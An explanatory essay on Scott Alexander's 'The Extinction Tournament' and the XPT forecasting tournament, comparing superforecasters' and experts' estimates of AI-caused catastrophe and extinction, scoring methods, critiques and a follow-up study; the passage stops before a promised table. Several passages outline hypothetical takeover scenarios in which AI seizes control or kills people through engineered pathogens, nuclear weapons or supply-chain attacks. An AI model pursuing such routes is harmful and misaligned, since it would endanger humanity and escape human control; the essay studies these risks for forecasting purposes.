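# Scott Alexander's "The Extinction Tournament": superforecasters, AI experts and the risk of extinction

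## The 2022 tournament and the disagreement it recorded

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander published the essay "The Extinction Tournament" on his blog Astral Codex Ten on 20 July 2023. It discusses the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which proven forecasters and subject experts estimated the chance that humanity would suffer a catastrophe or die out. Alexander considers why the two groups stayed so far apart on artificial intelligence and whether he should revise his own, much higher estimate of AI risk.

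The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which works on making forecasts better and more useful, ran the XPT from June to October 2022. In *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, about how the tournament began. In 2021, Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock looked for existing estimates of extinction risk. They found a much-cited table of personal guesses in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), and a few scattered surveys and reports in which the same terms had different meanings, so that "AI risk" could refer to anything from a nuisance to human extinction.

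FRI spent about six months on definitions. In the XPT, a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction is a fall of the human population below 5,000. Both definitions are based on deaths, while Ord's "existential catastrophe" also includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A future in which AI systems seized control but left most people alive could therefore meet Ord's definition and neither of the XPT's.

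### Who took part

A superforecaster is someone with an excellent record of forecasting short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found such people through government-funded tournaments. It asked participants questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be, and identified who did best over a year or two.

Tournaments of this kind use a scoring rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The best-known such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* = *p*. A low average penalty over many questions indicates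 skill.

The method requires many outcomes. Rose Hadshar pointed out, in a post written with FRI on the AI results, that nobody had scored superforecasters over decades. There was also little evidence that their skill carried over to technical subjects or unprecedented events. Forecasts of rare events are especially hard to judge. Karger said that most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions where the right answer lies between 20% and 80%. If one person says one in a million and another says one in a billion, the event will almost certainly not happen, and neither will look wrong.

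FRI recruited experts more loosely, writing to people in universities, industry and think tanks and asking its contacts to pass the word on. It also issued a public call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offering places to people interested in AI, biosecurity, climate or nuclear war. About 500 people applied as experts, and analysts sorted them by publications and work history. In the XPT, a domain expert is a participant whom FRI recruited for knowledge of one risk. There were about 30 domain experts on AI and only ten or so on nuclear war.

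Karger called this a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and AI extinction has long been a leading worry in that movement. Self-selection affected the superforecasters too. Three told Karger that they would not join because they thought the risks were not real and the experts were wrong. Critics later put more emphasis on who took part.

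The tournament had 169 participants. Bridget Williams, in another post written with FRI, counted 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's post reverses these totals, but 88 superforecasters answered its AI questions, so Williams's count must be right.

### Four stages

All participants had to answer the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also got a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024.

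In the first stage, participants entered their forecasts before seeing anyone else's. In the second, they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from all the fields mixed together, and could revise their forecasts. FRI then merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other on an online platform and revise again. In the last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts and had one more chance to revise. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

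At every stage FRI asked participants to explain their forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words of rationales. Each team combined its members' rationales into a wiki that gave the best case for the team's median forecast, the plausible cases for going higher or lower, and the main points of disagreement. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners got cash. FRI also set money aside to reward accuracy on the short-range questions in 2024 and 2030.

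### Reciprocal scoring

No such bonus works for forecasts about 2100, so FRI used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had described the method a few months earlier in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Skilled forecasters work in separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. They get feedback within days instead of waiting decades for the real outcome.

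Suppose an AI researcher, Ana, thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100. She enters 10% as her own belief and isn't paid for that answer. FRI also asks her to predict what the superforecasters will say. Having read their arguments, she guesses 1%, and their median turns out to be 0.5%. If the penalty is the squared gap in percentage points, hers is 0.25. It would have been about 90 if she had guessed 10%. Her payment doesn't depend on whether AI destroys humanity.

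This is meant to still reward the search for truth, but indirectly. If Ana expects the other forecasters to study the question carefully and report their best guess, and they expect the same of her, then her surest way to predict their forecasts is to work out the answer. Karger and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, and they concede that it holds only if the rules prevent collusion and lazy guessing. The method also depends on whose forecasts are being predicted, since a sensible person asked to predict a random passer-by's answer to a hard question might just say 50%.

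Some evidence suggests that reciprocal scoring works. In an earlier experiment, Karger and his collaborators divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One got no reward for accuracy, one earned money for being close to the truth, and one earned money for being close to the superforecasters. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. But the questions were short-range, and superforecasters are known to be good at those. Reciprocal scoring cannot reward Ana for being right where the superforecasters are all wrong, unless she first persuades enough of them to move their median.

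Hadshar lists incentives among the things that set the XPT apart from ordinary expert surveys, but the headline figures are mostly participants' own stated beliefs, and participants were not paid for those answers on the long-range questions.

### The forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the totals across all causes, and Hadshar's post gives the AI figures. All are medians.

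| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The first two rows cover experts from every field, the last two only the AI experts. For the earlier dates, the AI medians were these:

| AI outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 |
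|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% |

The AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 at 200 times the superforecasters' figure. For 2100 their figure was about eight times as high, though the gap in percentage points was far larger. Waiting will not settle the disagreement. If humanity reaches 2100 without an AI extinction, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99.62% and the experts 97%, which favours the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

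Both groups put the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts did not give higher numbers for everything. Such events can be counted in the geological record, and Karger took the agreement as a sign that the gap on AI does not come from a general failure by experts to handle small probabilities. The superforecasters did not think the risk from AI was negligible. They rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war (0.074%), although they rated a nuclear catastrophe (4%) almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe.

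It is unclear how literally to take any of these numbers. FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between those of the two XPT groups. It then showed the same people a list of known small probabilities, such as that of dying by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million. In follow-up work, several respondents picked the lowest number on the list, whatever it was, so the second answer may be no better than the first. As of the 2024 interview, FRI had not tried this on the superforecasters or the experts, who should be more used to probabilities. Still, so large a change among people whose first estimates were roughly similar to the XPT groups' is a reason not to put much weight on the difference between 0.38% and, say, 0.1%.

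### Was it about whether AGI would arrive?

The superforecasters mostly did believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can do. One question asked how likely it was that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm, by a given year, that AGI existed. For 2100, the AI experts gave about 87% and the superforecasters about 75%. On a separate question, about an "advanced AI" with a long list of capabilities, the median date was 2046 for the AI experts and 2060 for the superforecasters.

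Much depends on how AGI is defined, though. In a survey after the tournament, FRI described it as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation, and the superforecasters gave that only a 13% chance by 2070. They also gave a 2% to 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, while the AI experts gave 25%. So both groups expected impressive machines but disagreed about how much they would change the world.

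The same survey tests this more directly, because it asked people to assume that AGI in this strong sense had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was then six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement remained.

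In their written rationales, participants who gave low estimates of the risk of extinction from AI argued that killing everyone is a huge logistical problem, that millions of people live in remote places where an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and that humans would fight back or never hand over critical systems. Those who gave high estimates pointed to engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that a hostile system might need to succeed only once. They expected people to hand over control because it would be so efficient.

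The point about remote survivors bears much more on extinction than on catastrophe, and the medians suggest that it explains little of the disagreement. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it implies that the superforecasters thought roughly one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, which is close to the experts' one in four. The two groups differed more, by a factor of nearly six, on how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity.

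### How little anyone moved

The tournament paid participants for persuading one another, but few changed their minds, even among the most active. Forecasts moved most clearly on AI extinction by 2100, where the experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger was wary of drawing conclusions from even this change. News during those months may have moved the experts, and 51% of them dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, which makes it hard to compare the start with the finish.

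*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the standard deviation of answers to the Bostrom question fell by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among experts. A few outlying probabilities can inflate a standard deviation, so the increase among experts may reflect a handful of people. Even so, there is little sign that the experts talked each other into a consensus.

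Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, thought some were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one unproductive exchange, an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster replied that the book was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

Across the groups, people who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. This might reflect temperament or a general view about how fragile the world is. It might also be coherent, since someone who expects powerful AI could expect it to make engineered pathogens and wars more likely.

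The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts also gave lower risks. The median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. This supports the low numbers if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had spent years discussing forecasts together; the two groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. And the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, which would have lowered their scores whether or not they were right about AI.

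Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

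## What Alexander argued in July 2023

Alexander already put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, eleven times the AI experts' median and nearly ninety times the superforecasters'. He opens by explaining that the XPT was supposed to produce consensus estimates of the main global risks, though the two groups did not reach a consensus. Jeremiah Prophet (2023) reprinted these opening paragraphs in the podcast version of *The Extinction Tournament*.

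The XPT's estimates of extinction risk, 6% from experts and 1% from superforecasters, were also below the best-known earlier figure. Alexander cites Toby Ord as giving a 16% chance of extinction over the coming century (Alexander typed 2020 as the end date, an obvious slip). Part of the difference comes from Ord's broader definition.

### Had the participants heard the arguments?

Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments for AI extinction. He thought this might be true even of the AI experts, if FRI had recruited "people who make robot arms or something". If so, a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, would not be enough for even a smart person to absorb the subject.

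Alexander drew on Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most of the others. McCluskey described the experience on the forum LessWrong, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) summarises that account in *AI #21*. McCluskey got little substantive engagement. People kept suggesting that recent AI progress was all hype, and one doubted that an AI could understand causality. McCluskey referred this person to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about cause and effect. McCluskey also complained that the organisers had spread everyone's attention over too many questions.

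To make his case, McCluskey wanted to measure what fraction of human thinking the most general AI system of the day could replace. His impression was that this had risen from under 1% a decade earlier to around 10% in 2022, growing faster than linearly, but he could not support it with solid evidence. Superforecasters who remembered decades of overpromising about AI had some reason to want stronger evidence.

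Unfamiliarity with the arguments about AI risk explains the superforecasters' low estimates better than the experts'. Many of the XPT's experts had been to effective altruism meetups, where they would probably have heard that AI might kill everyone, so the panel is unlikely to have consisted of robot-arm engineers who didn't know the arguments. If knowing the arguments were enough to bring someone to Alexander's estimate of 33%, the AI experts should have ended up much closer to it than 3%. Their median also moved away from his estimate during the tournament, although dropouts may account for that.

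### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

Alexander next pointed out that the forecasts were old, made before the release of ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4. The public conversation about AI changed noticeably after those releases. He thought the superforecasters' answers to two of the shorter-range questions already lagged behind events.

One forecast was about the cost of the most expensive AI training run. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, and the experts said $65 million. By July 2023, a leak had suggested that GPT-4 cost $63 million to train. The experts' figure was much closer, but it would also be too low if a lab trained a slightly more expensive model before the deadline.

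The other was about the Turing test, in which a judge talks by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The superforecasters expected a machine to pass the XPT's version in 2060, and the experts in 2045. Alexander thought that GPT-4 was already very close and that some system would pass by the 2030s. Nobody had yet run the test, so he was comparing their forecasts with his own.

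Alexander concluded that the experts looked better than the superforecasters on both questions. That is fair, but two questions chosen after the event are a small sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later covered 38 questions and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both questions are also only distantly related to extinction. Someone who underestimates what a company will spend on a model could still be right that the model won't cause extinction.

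### The Metaculus adjustment

Alexander then tried to guess what the superforecasters would say if FRI asked them again. He used Metaculus, a public forecasting site where anyone can enter probabilities and revise them. Its users put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30% in the summer of 2022 and at 38% a year later. Over the same period, their estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI rose from 6% to 15%. Alexander supposed that the superforecasters' estimates would have risen by the same factors.

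| Catastrophe by 2100 | Metaculus, 2022 | Metaculus, 2023 | Factor | XPT superforecasters | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 30% | 38% | 1.27 | 9% | 11.4% |
| AI | 6% | 15% | 2.5 | 2.13% | 5.3% |

He rounded the results to 11% and 5%.

Strictly speaking, he should have scaled the odds instead of the percentages. Under Bayes' rule, people who agree on how strongly a piece of news supports a hypothesis should multiply their odds by the same factor, whatever their starting odds. The rise from 6% to 15% multiplies the odds by about 2.8, and the rise from 30% to 38% multiplies them by about 1.4. For the superforecasters this gives 5.7% for AI and 12.4% in total, so scaling the percentages instead makes little difference.

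It matters more whether superforecasters would have reacted to the news as Metaculus users did. Alexander guessed that Metaculus started so much higher because it is popular with rationalists, members of an online movement devoted to clear reasoning, who already worry about existential risk. They may be more likely to see GPT-4 as a sign of danger than a superforecaster who suspects hype. The site's membership could also have changed during a year when AI was constantly in the news.

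Even if the adjustment is right, it leaves the superforecasters far below the AI experts. The experts had presumably read the same news, and scaling their 12% by the same factor gives 30%. Alexander's own 33% was for extinction, not catastrophe, and multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2.5 gives only about 1%.

Alexander put only limited weight on the adjustment. He wrote that the main thing people had learned since 2022 was that AI might come sooner, and that most participants had already agreed that AGI would arrive by 2100. For someone forecasting what happens before 2100, moving AGI from 2060 to 2035 adds some years in which things can go wrong and removes some years of preparation, but it shouldn't turn a tiny risk into a large one.

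Alexander was right that timelines explain little of the gap between his estimate of extinction risk and the superforecasters'. They may have meant something weak by AGI, which would leave room for stronger AI to surprise them. But even when FRI's later survey asked them to assume that AGI in the strong sense had arrived by 2070, their estimate of extinction only reached 1%. By this measure, a superforecaster who became completely convinced of short timelines would still be at about a thirtieth of Alexander's figure.

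### Where there were no trends to extend

Alexander also compared the two groups' forecasts on questions unrelated to AI. When there was a clear trend or historical record, both groups mostly extended it and reached similar answers. The superforecasters gave lower estimates than the other group on questions without one.

His best example is natural pandemics. The XPT asked for the chance that one would kill more than 1% of humanity, a lower bar than its general definition of catastrophe. Alexander estimated from several centuries of plagues that such an event has about a 25% chance of happening in any given century. About 78 years remained until 2100, so the chance of at least one was 1 − 0.75^0.78, or about 20%. Medicine and epidemiology are better than they were for most of those centuries, which is a reason to go lower. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and he found both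 reasonable. Mowshowitz disagreed, and thought that modern conditions also help diseases spread. Forecasting when the World Health Organization would next declare an emergency was easier still, because forecasters could count its past declarations.

Catastrophes by the XPT's main definition, which required the deaths of 10% of humanity within five years, have hardly any precedents. Alexander noted that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the people then alive, but over a few decades. The Black Death came closer to meeting the definition than that timespan suggests, since its main wave lasted only from 1346 to 1353. Even if it counted, it would be only one event in recorded history.

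Forecasters call this method taking the outside view. Alexander had described it in *Book Review* (2016), his review of Tetlock's *Superforecasting*, using the example of a war between North and South Korea. A poor forecaster thinks North Korea is crazy and puts the chance of war at 90%. A superforecaster first notices that the Koreas haven't fought for about fifty years, so the chance of war in any one decade shouldn't be much more than 20%. The superforecaster then takes the inside view, adjusting the number for what is known about the present situation.

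Base rates offer little help in forecasting AI extinction. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, which suggests a very low number, but no earlier technology could think for itself, so it isn't clear that they belong in the same class as AI. The forecast then depends almost entirely on the inside view, where superforecasters have no special record. Forecasters who start with low probabilities for unprecedented events will also score very well until one of those events happens. This doesn't show that the superforecasters were wrong about AI, but it makes their record on elections and gold prices weaker evidence that they were right.

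### Overruling the pilot

None of this entirely satisfied Alexander, and he then asked more generally whether it can be reasonable to disagree with both the best experts and the best forecasters.

Alexander thinks ordinary people are sometimes entitled to disagree with experts. Experts can know their subject well but be bad at statistics and prediction, or they may have incentives to say something other than the truth. But he acknowledges that this can sound like a passenger offering to fly the plane because the pilots are out of touch. People who deny the Moon landings, or who doubt that Covid vaccines work, also believe they have seen through the experts.

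The XPT was awkward for Alexander because it seemed to address his usual excuses for discounting experts. One is that experts are bad at prediction, but the XPT included people chosen for being good at it. Another is that experts have bad incentives, but FRI had paid participants for accuracy and persuasion. "All of my usual arguments have been stripped away," he wrote, and he joked that the study might have been designed to make him sweat.

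Alexander gave the tournament too much credit. He imagined a poll of all the world's top experts with the right incentives, but FRI had a convenience sample of about 30 people on AI and did not pay them for their own long-range estimates. The pilot is also a poor comparison, because a pilot lands a plane several times a week and everyone on board can tell whether it went well. AI experts and superforecasters have had no such practice at predicting extinction. Alexander hadn't either, so their weak credentials leave everyone with less to rely on and give no reason to trust his 33%.

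Alexander also resisted because the participants' arguments were "the same dumb arguments" he rolled his eyes at elsewhere, which made it harder for him to take their numbers seriously. This reaction is natural and sometimes sound, since bad reasons for a conclusion are evidence that its supporters haven't found good ones. But it relies on his own judgement of the arguments, and the question was whether he should trust that judgement over theirs. The arguments may have seemed dumb to him because he didn't understand the subject well enough.

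### Two theories of updating

Alexander wondered what it would even mean for evidence to force someone to update, that is, to change a probability. He described two theories.

On the inside-view theory, Alexander should treat the tournament as one more piece of evidence, along with the arguments about AI and his opinion of the people who took part. He should then consult "the mysterious lobe of your brain" that handles such questions and accept the resulting estimate, even if it is the same as before. People form most of their beliefs this way, and it lets him use everything he knows. But it also puts no limit on stubbornness, because the Moon-landing denier can use the same method and keep his belief.

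Under the outside-view theory, the disagreement itself is a reason for Alexander to move most or all of the way to the experts' number. Many people have felt sure that they were right and a body of experts was wrong, and most of them were mistaken. Alexander's confidence feels the same to him as theirs did to them, so he should expect to be wrong about as often as they were.

If followed strictly, this rule would stop anyone from ever being the first to notice something. It also depends on which cases count as similar. Alexander would look foolish if he grouped himself with amateurs who overrule professionals, but much better if he grouped himself with people who spent years on an unusual subject before most professionals took it up. To choose between these groups, he has to think about the details of AI, which returns him to the inside view.

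The theory also doesn't settle how far he should move. The two groups in the XPT disagreed, giving estimates of 3% and 0.38%. If he treated the superforecasters as his equals, a simple average of his 33% and their 0.38% would put him at about 17%. The geometric mean of the odds, which is often a better way to combine very small probabilities, would put him at about 4%.

As a compromise, Alexander considered acting on the outside view "in order to be a good citizen" while keeping the inside-view estimate intact. Acting on the outside view avoids imposing a minority opinion on everyone else. Keeping the inside-view estimate separate is meant to stop other people from counting the same opinion twice.

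Alexander worried about feedback loops and cascades when people share their estimates. Suppose Ben, Cara and Dan each study a risk alone and arrive at 30%, 2% and 1%. Their independent estimates average 11%. But Cara talks to Ben, splits the difference, and tells people 16%. Dan then hears 30% from Ben and 16% from Cara, averages these with his own 1%, and gets about 16%. He has unknowingly counted Ben's opinion one and a half times. If Ben now hears that both of the others have arrived at 16%, he may take this as independent support for his high estimate, although much of it came from him.

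Reciprocal scoring had partly built this separation into the XPT. It is harder for a writer with a large audience to maintain, because publishing a number is itself an action. Alexander's 33% influences people who will never hear about the lower number he has agreed to act on.

The compromise might also matter less for policy than it seems to. With about eight billion people alive, even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction means an expected 30 million deaths, which is enough to justify a lot of safety research. The choice of estimate would matter more for a drastic policy such as stopping AI development altogether. Someone who put the risk at 33% might accept that policy almost regardless of what humanity would give up, while someone who put it at 0.38% would want to weigh those losses first.

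Alexander lowered his estimate in response to the tournament, but not all the way to its numbers. One reader thought he had lowered it by about the right amount, and another thought he should have lowered it much more. On 1 August he wrote that FRI was still releasing material from the tournament and that he planned to cover some of it in a later post, along with the best reader comments. The archive page *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* preserves this note.

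## Replies from participants and critics, and a second study, 2023–2024

About a dozen XPT participants replied to Alexander's essay or to FRI's posts, and they gave very different accounts of the debate. These accounts are anecdotal, because each participant had mostly seen only one team and people with a grievance may have been more inclined to comment.

### Thin debate, or good debate that changed nothing

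One participant believed FRI had counted them as a superforecaster, but said they weren't one. Only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and the participant thought it was hardly better than ordinary internet argument. One member of the group believed humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. Another participant remembered people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

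Participants' accounts also suggested that the experts were loosely selected. A software engineer with no forecasting experience had applied after seeing the tournament mentioned on Alexander's blog. They were surprised to get in and guessed that FRI had classed them as an expert. A biologist admitted to copying everyone else's answers on AI, but this did not affect the AI experts' medians, which excluded experts from other fields.

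Other participants had a better experience. One described a team that discussed many routes to extinction, including AI, and produced several detailed, well-supported rationales. Opinions on AI hardly moved, but neither did opinions on nuclear war or natural pandemics. Another said the best discussions came in the later stages, which people who gave up early would have missed.

McCluskey had complained that sceptics wouldn't engage with the case for AI risk. Another participant made a similar complaint about the people who were worried, saying that most had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with serious critics such as the researcher Quintin Pope.

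A few absurd answers barely affect a median, so the careless forecasters probably didn't distort the headline figures much. Thin discussion is a bigger problem for judging whether forecasters could persuade each other, because if most of a team stayed silent, its failure to converge is weak evidence of what a thorough debate would have done.

The replies also cast doubt on Alexander's guess that the superforecasters would have raised their estimates after ChatGPT. The software engineer was astonished by ChatGPT but lowered their estimate of extinction from AI, from 3% to between 2% and 2.5%, because ChatGPT seemed to show that a capable AI need not have dangerous goals of its own. Another participant raised theirs from 22% to somewhere in the thirties.

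### Fewer than 5,000 survivors

Some superforecasters defended their low estimates by pointing to the XPT's threshold for extinction. One wrote that AI would need to hunt down desert nomads, Amazonian tribes, Pacific islanders, American survivalists and billionaires in New Zealand bunkers. But this forecaster put the risk at about 3%, the same as the AI experts' median, after allowing for methods nobody has thought of yet.

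Another superforecaster, who has a doctorate in machine learning, argued that the world's governments couldn't exterminate humanity even if they all conspired to. There aren't enough nuclear weapons, and it would be hard to produce a disease as deadly as Ebola that spreads like a cold. An AI would also need people to maintain its power stations until robots could take over. Society adopts technology slowly. Personal computers, for example, took decades to show up in productivity statistics. There would probably be several rival AIs, with different owners and interests and no reason to cooperate on killing everyone.

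These arguments are stronger for the next ten years than for the rest of the century. A technology that takes three decades to spread can still do so well before 2100, and an AI much smarter than people might invent weapons that governments don't have.

The threshold can't explain most of the disagreement either, because the groups were also far apart on the catastrophe question, where the survival of remote tribes hardly affects the answer. Disagreements about slow adoption and rivalry between AIs do bear on that question, but they concern AI rather than FRI's threshold.

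### Who volunteers to forecast extinction

Critics on the other side said that FRI had recruited experts who were already worried, and pointed to the 42% who had attended an effective altruism meetup. People often study a danger because it frightens them, and those willing to spend months forecasting human extinction are probably more open to the idea than their colleagues. Some commenters added that experts' careers depend on other people taking the danger seriously.

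One critic also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. FRI's background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, and four of them were exactly 5%. The experts' median ended up near 5%, but the superforecasters, who had the same list, ended up far lower. The participant who had started at 22% thought the list led people to give lower numbers, because they didn't want to sound more extreme than the best-known pessimists.

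Selection is a good reason not to treat 3% as the opinion of AI researchers in general, but a weaker reason to think the number is wrong, since people who had found the arguments convincing on their merits would also have gone to the meetups.

### Scores that barely register small probabilities

Another commenter questioned whether superforecasters had ever shown any skill at small probabilities. Tournaments had picked them out by their Brier scores. If the true chance of an event is *p* and someone forecasts *q*, the expected score simplifies to

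*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term is unavoidable, so the expected extra penalty for a wrong forecast is (*p* − *q*)², which depends only on the size of the error. Saying 0% when the true probability is 10% adds the same penalty as saying 50% when it is 60%, although the first forecaster has called a real danger impossible.

Suppose the true chance of some event is 3% and a forecaster says 0.38%. Under squared-error scoring, the average extra penalty is 0.0262², or about 0.0007. This is small compared with the effect of luck, so it would take roughly 700 independent questions of this kind before a forecaster who said 3% had an average lead twice its standard error. A logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would still need about 400.

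Forecasters who round small risks down to zero can therefore look excellent. Someone who says 0% on ten questions where the true probability is 10% has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing none of the events happen. The commenter had managed a superforecaster who often gave 0% to realistic possibilities and explained that they just weren't going to happen.

The Brier score objection is sound, and it removes much of the reason to defer to superforecasters on AI extinction. But it doesn't support the experts, most of whom had no forecasting record. The two groups' agreement on natural risks, which reassured Karger, doesn't answer the objection, because there is no geological record for AI.

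### AGI in an ordinary world

Mowshowitz thought the superforecasters' answers were inconsistent. They gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2100, but he saw no sign that they had adjusted their other forecasts to match. In *AI #21* he wrote that the only ordinary question about 2100 he could find was on global temperature, and that the forecasters seemed to assume AGI would make no difference to it. He compared this to the cartoon *Futurama*, where machines are as clever as people and life goes on much as before. He argued that someone might have good reasons to expect humanity to survive AGI, but that anyone who expects it to change almost nothing hasn't understood what AGI is. He felt safe ignoring such a person's estimate of extinction risk.

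Mowshowitz had missed the question on economic growth, which supports his case better than the one on temperature, because the superforecasters thought growth above 15% in any year very unlikely. But 15% is a very high threshold. Their answer is consistent with growth of 5% a year for 78 years, which would make the economy 45 times as large, compared with ten times at 3% a year.

The 75% forecast was also for a system that Nick Bostrom would accept as AGI, which might fall well short of replacing most workers, so the forecasts are not strictly incoherent. But if machines can do roughly everything people can and the economy still isn't transformed, something must be preventing it, and the superforecasters' medians don't show what they thought that was. FRI put the question to some of them in its next study.

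### FRI tries again

FRI ran this second study in April and May 2023, before Alexander's essay appeared, and published it in March 2024. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to identify evidence that would change their minds. One explanation Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues wanted to test was that tournament participants had never absorbed the arguments. Their paper, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, cites Alexander's suspicion that this was so.

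FRI recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had each put the risk of human extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and had stood out for good rationales and a cooperative manner. FRI expected the 11 concerned participants to put the risk above 10%. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and through a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

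Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from Google's AI lab DeepMind. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, they also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's views.

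The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

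After two months, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to growing attention to AI among governments and the public after GPT-4, so the debate may have changed forecasts even less than the medians suggest. Their explanation is also evidence against a commenter's theory that experts give high numbers because they assume nobody will try to prevent disaster, since these three were evidently taking prevention into account.

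FRI also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics said 1% and the concerned group said 32%. The sceptics' answer was about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe, so the difficulty of wiping out humanity affected their estimates. But the gap between the groups, in percentage points, was wider than for existential catastrophe.

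### What stubborn sceptics can show

FRI had chosen people who had already spent months in the XPT without becoming worried, so it is not very surprising that another two months didn't persuade them. Randomly chosen superforecasters might have changed their views more.

This objection is only partly right. The median superforecaster in the XPT put the risk at 0.38%, so more than half of the superforecasters would have met the 1% cut-off. The concerned group was less typical of its side, since even its final median of 20% was far above the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction. FRI had deliberately picked a strong disagreement to study. The result doesn't measure how persuadable an average forecaster is, but it shows that careful people can still disagree after a long, well-organised debate.

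### Four explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against one of them, that the groups hadn't engaged with or understood each other. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of the other side's arguments largely matched what that side wrote. Both groups knew, for example, that sceptics thought killing everyone would be hard and that the concerned group thought nobody knew how to control an advanced AI's goals.

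This is evidence against Alexander's theory that sceptics simply hadn't heard the arguments. But people can repeat an argument without understanding why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. A stricter test would have asked judges to guess which side had written each summary.

#### Different expectations for the next few years

Perhaps the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, and would agree once they knew what had happened. To test this, FRI looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the best into forecasting questions, and asked how likely each event was and what the risk would be if it happened. From each person's answers, it then calculated the risk if the event didn't happen.

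The table gives medians for four of the cruxes.

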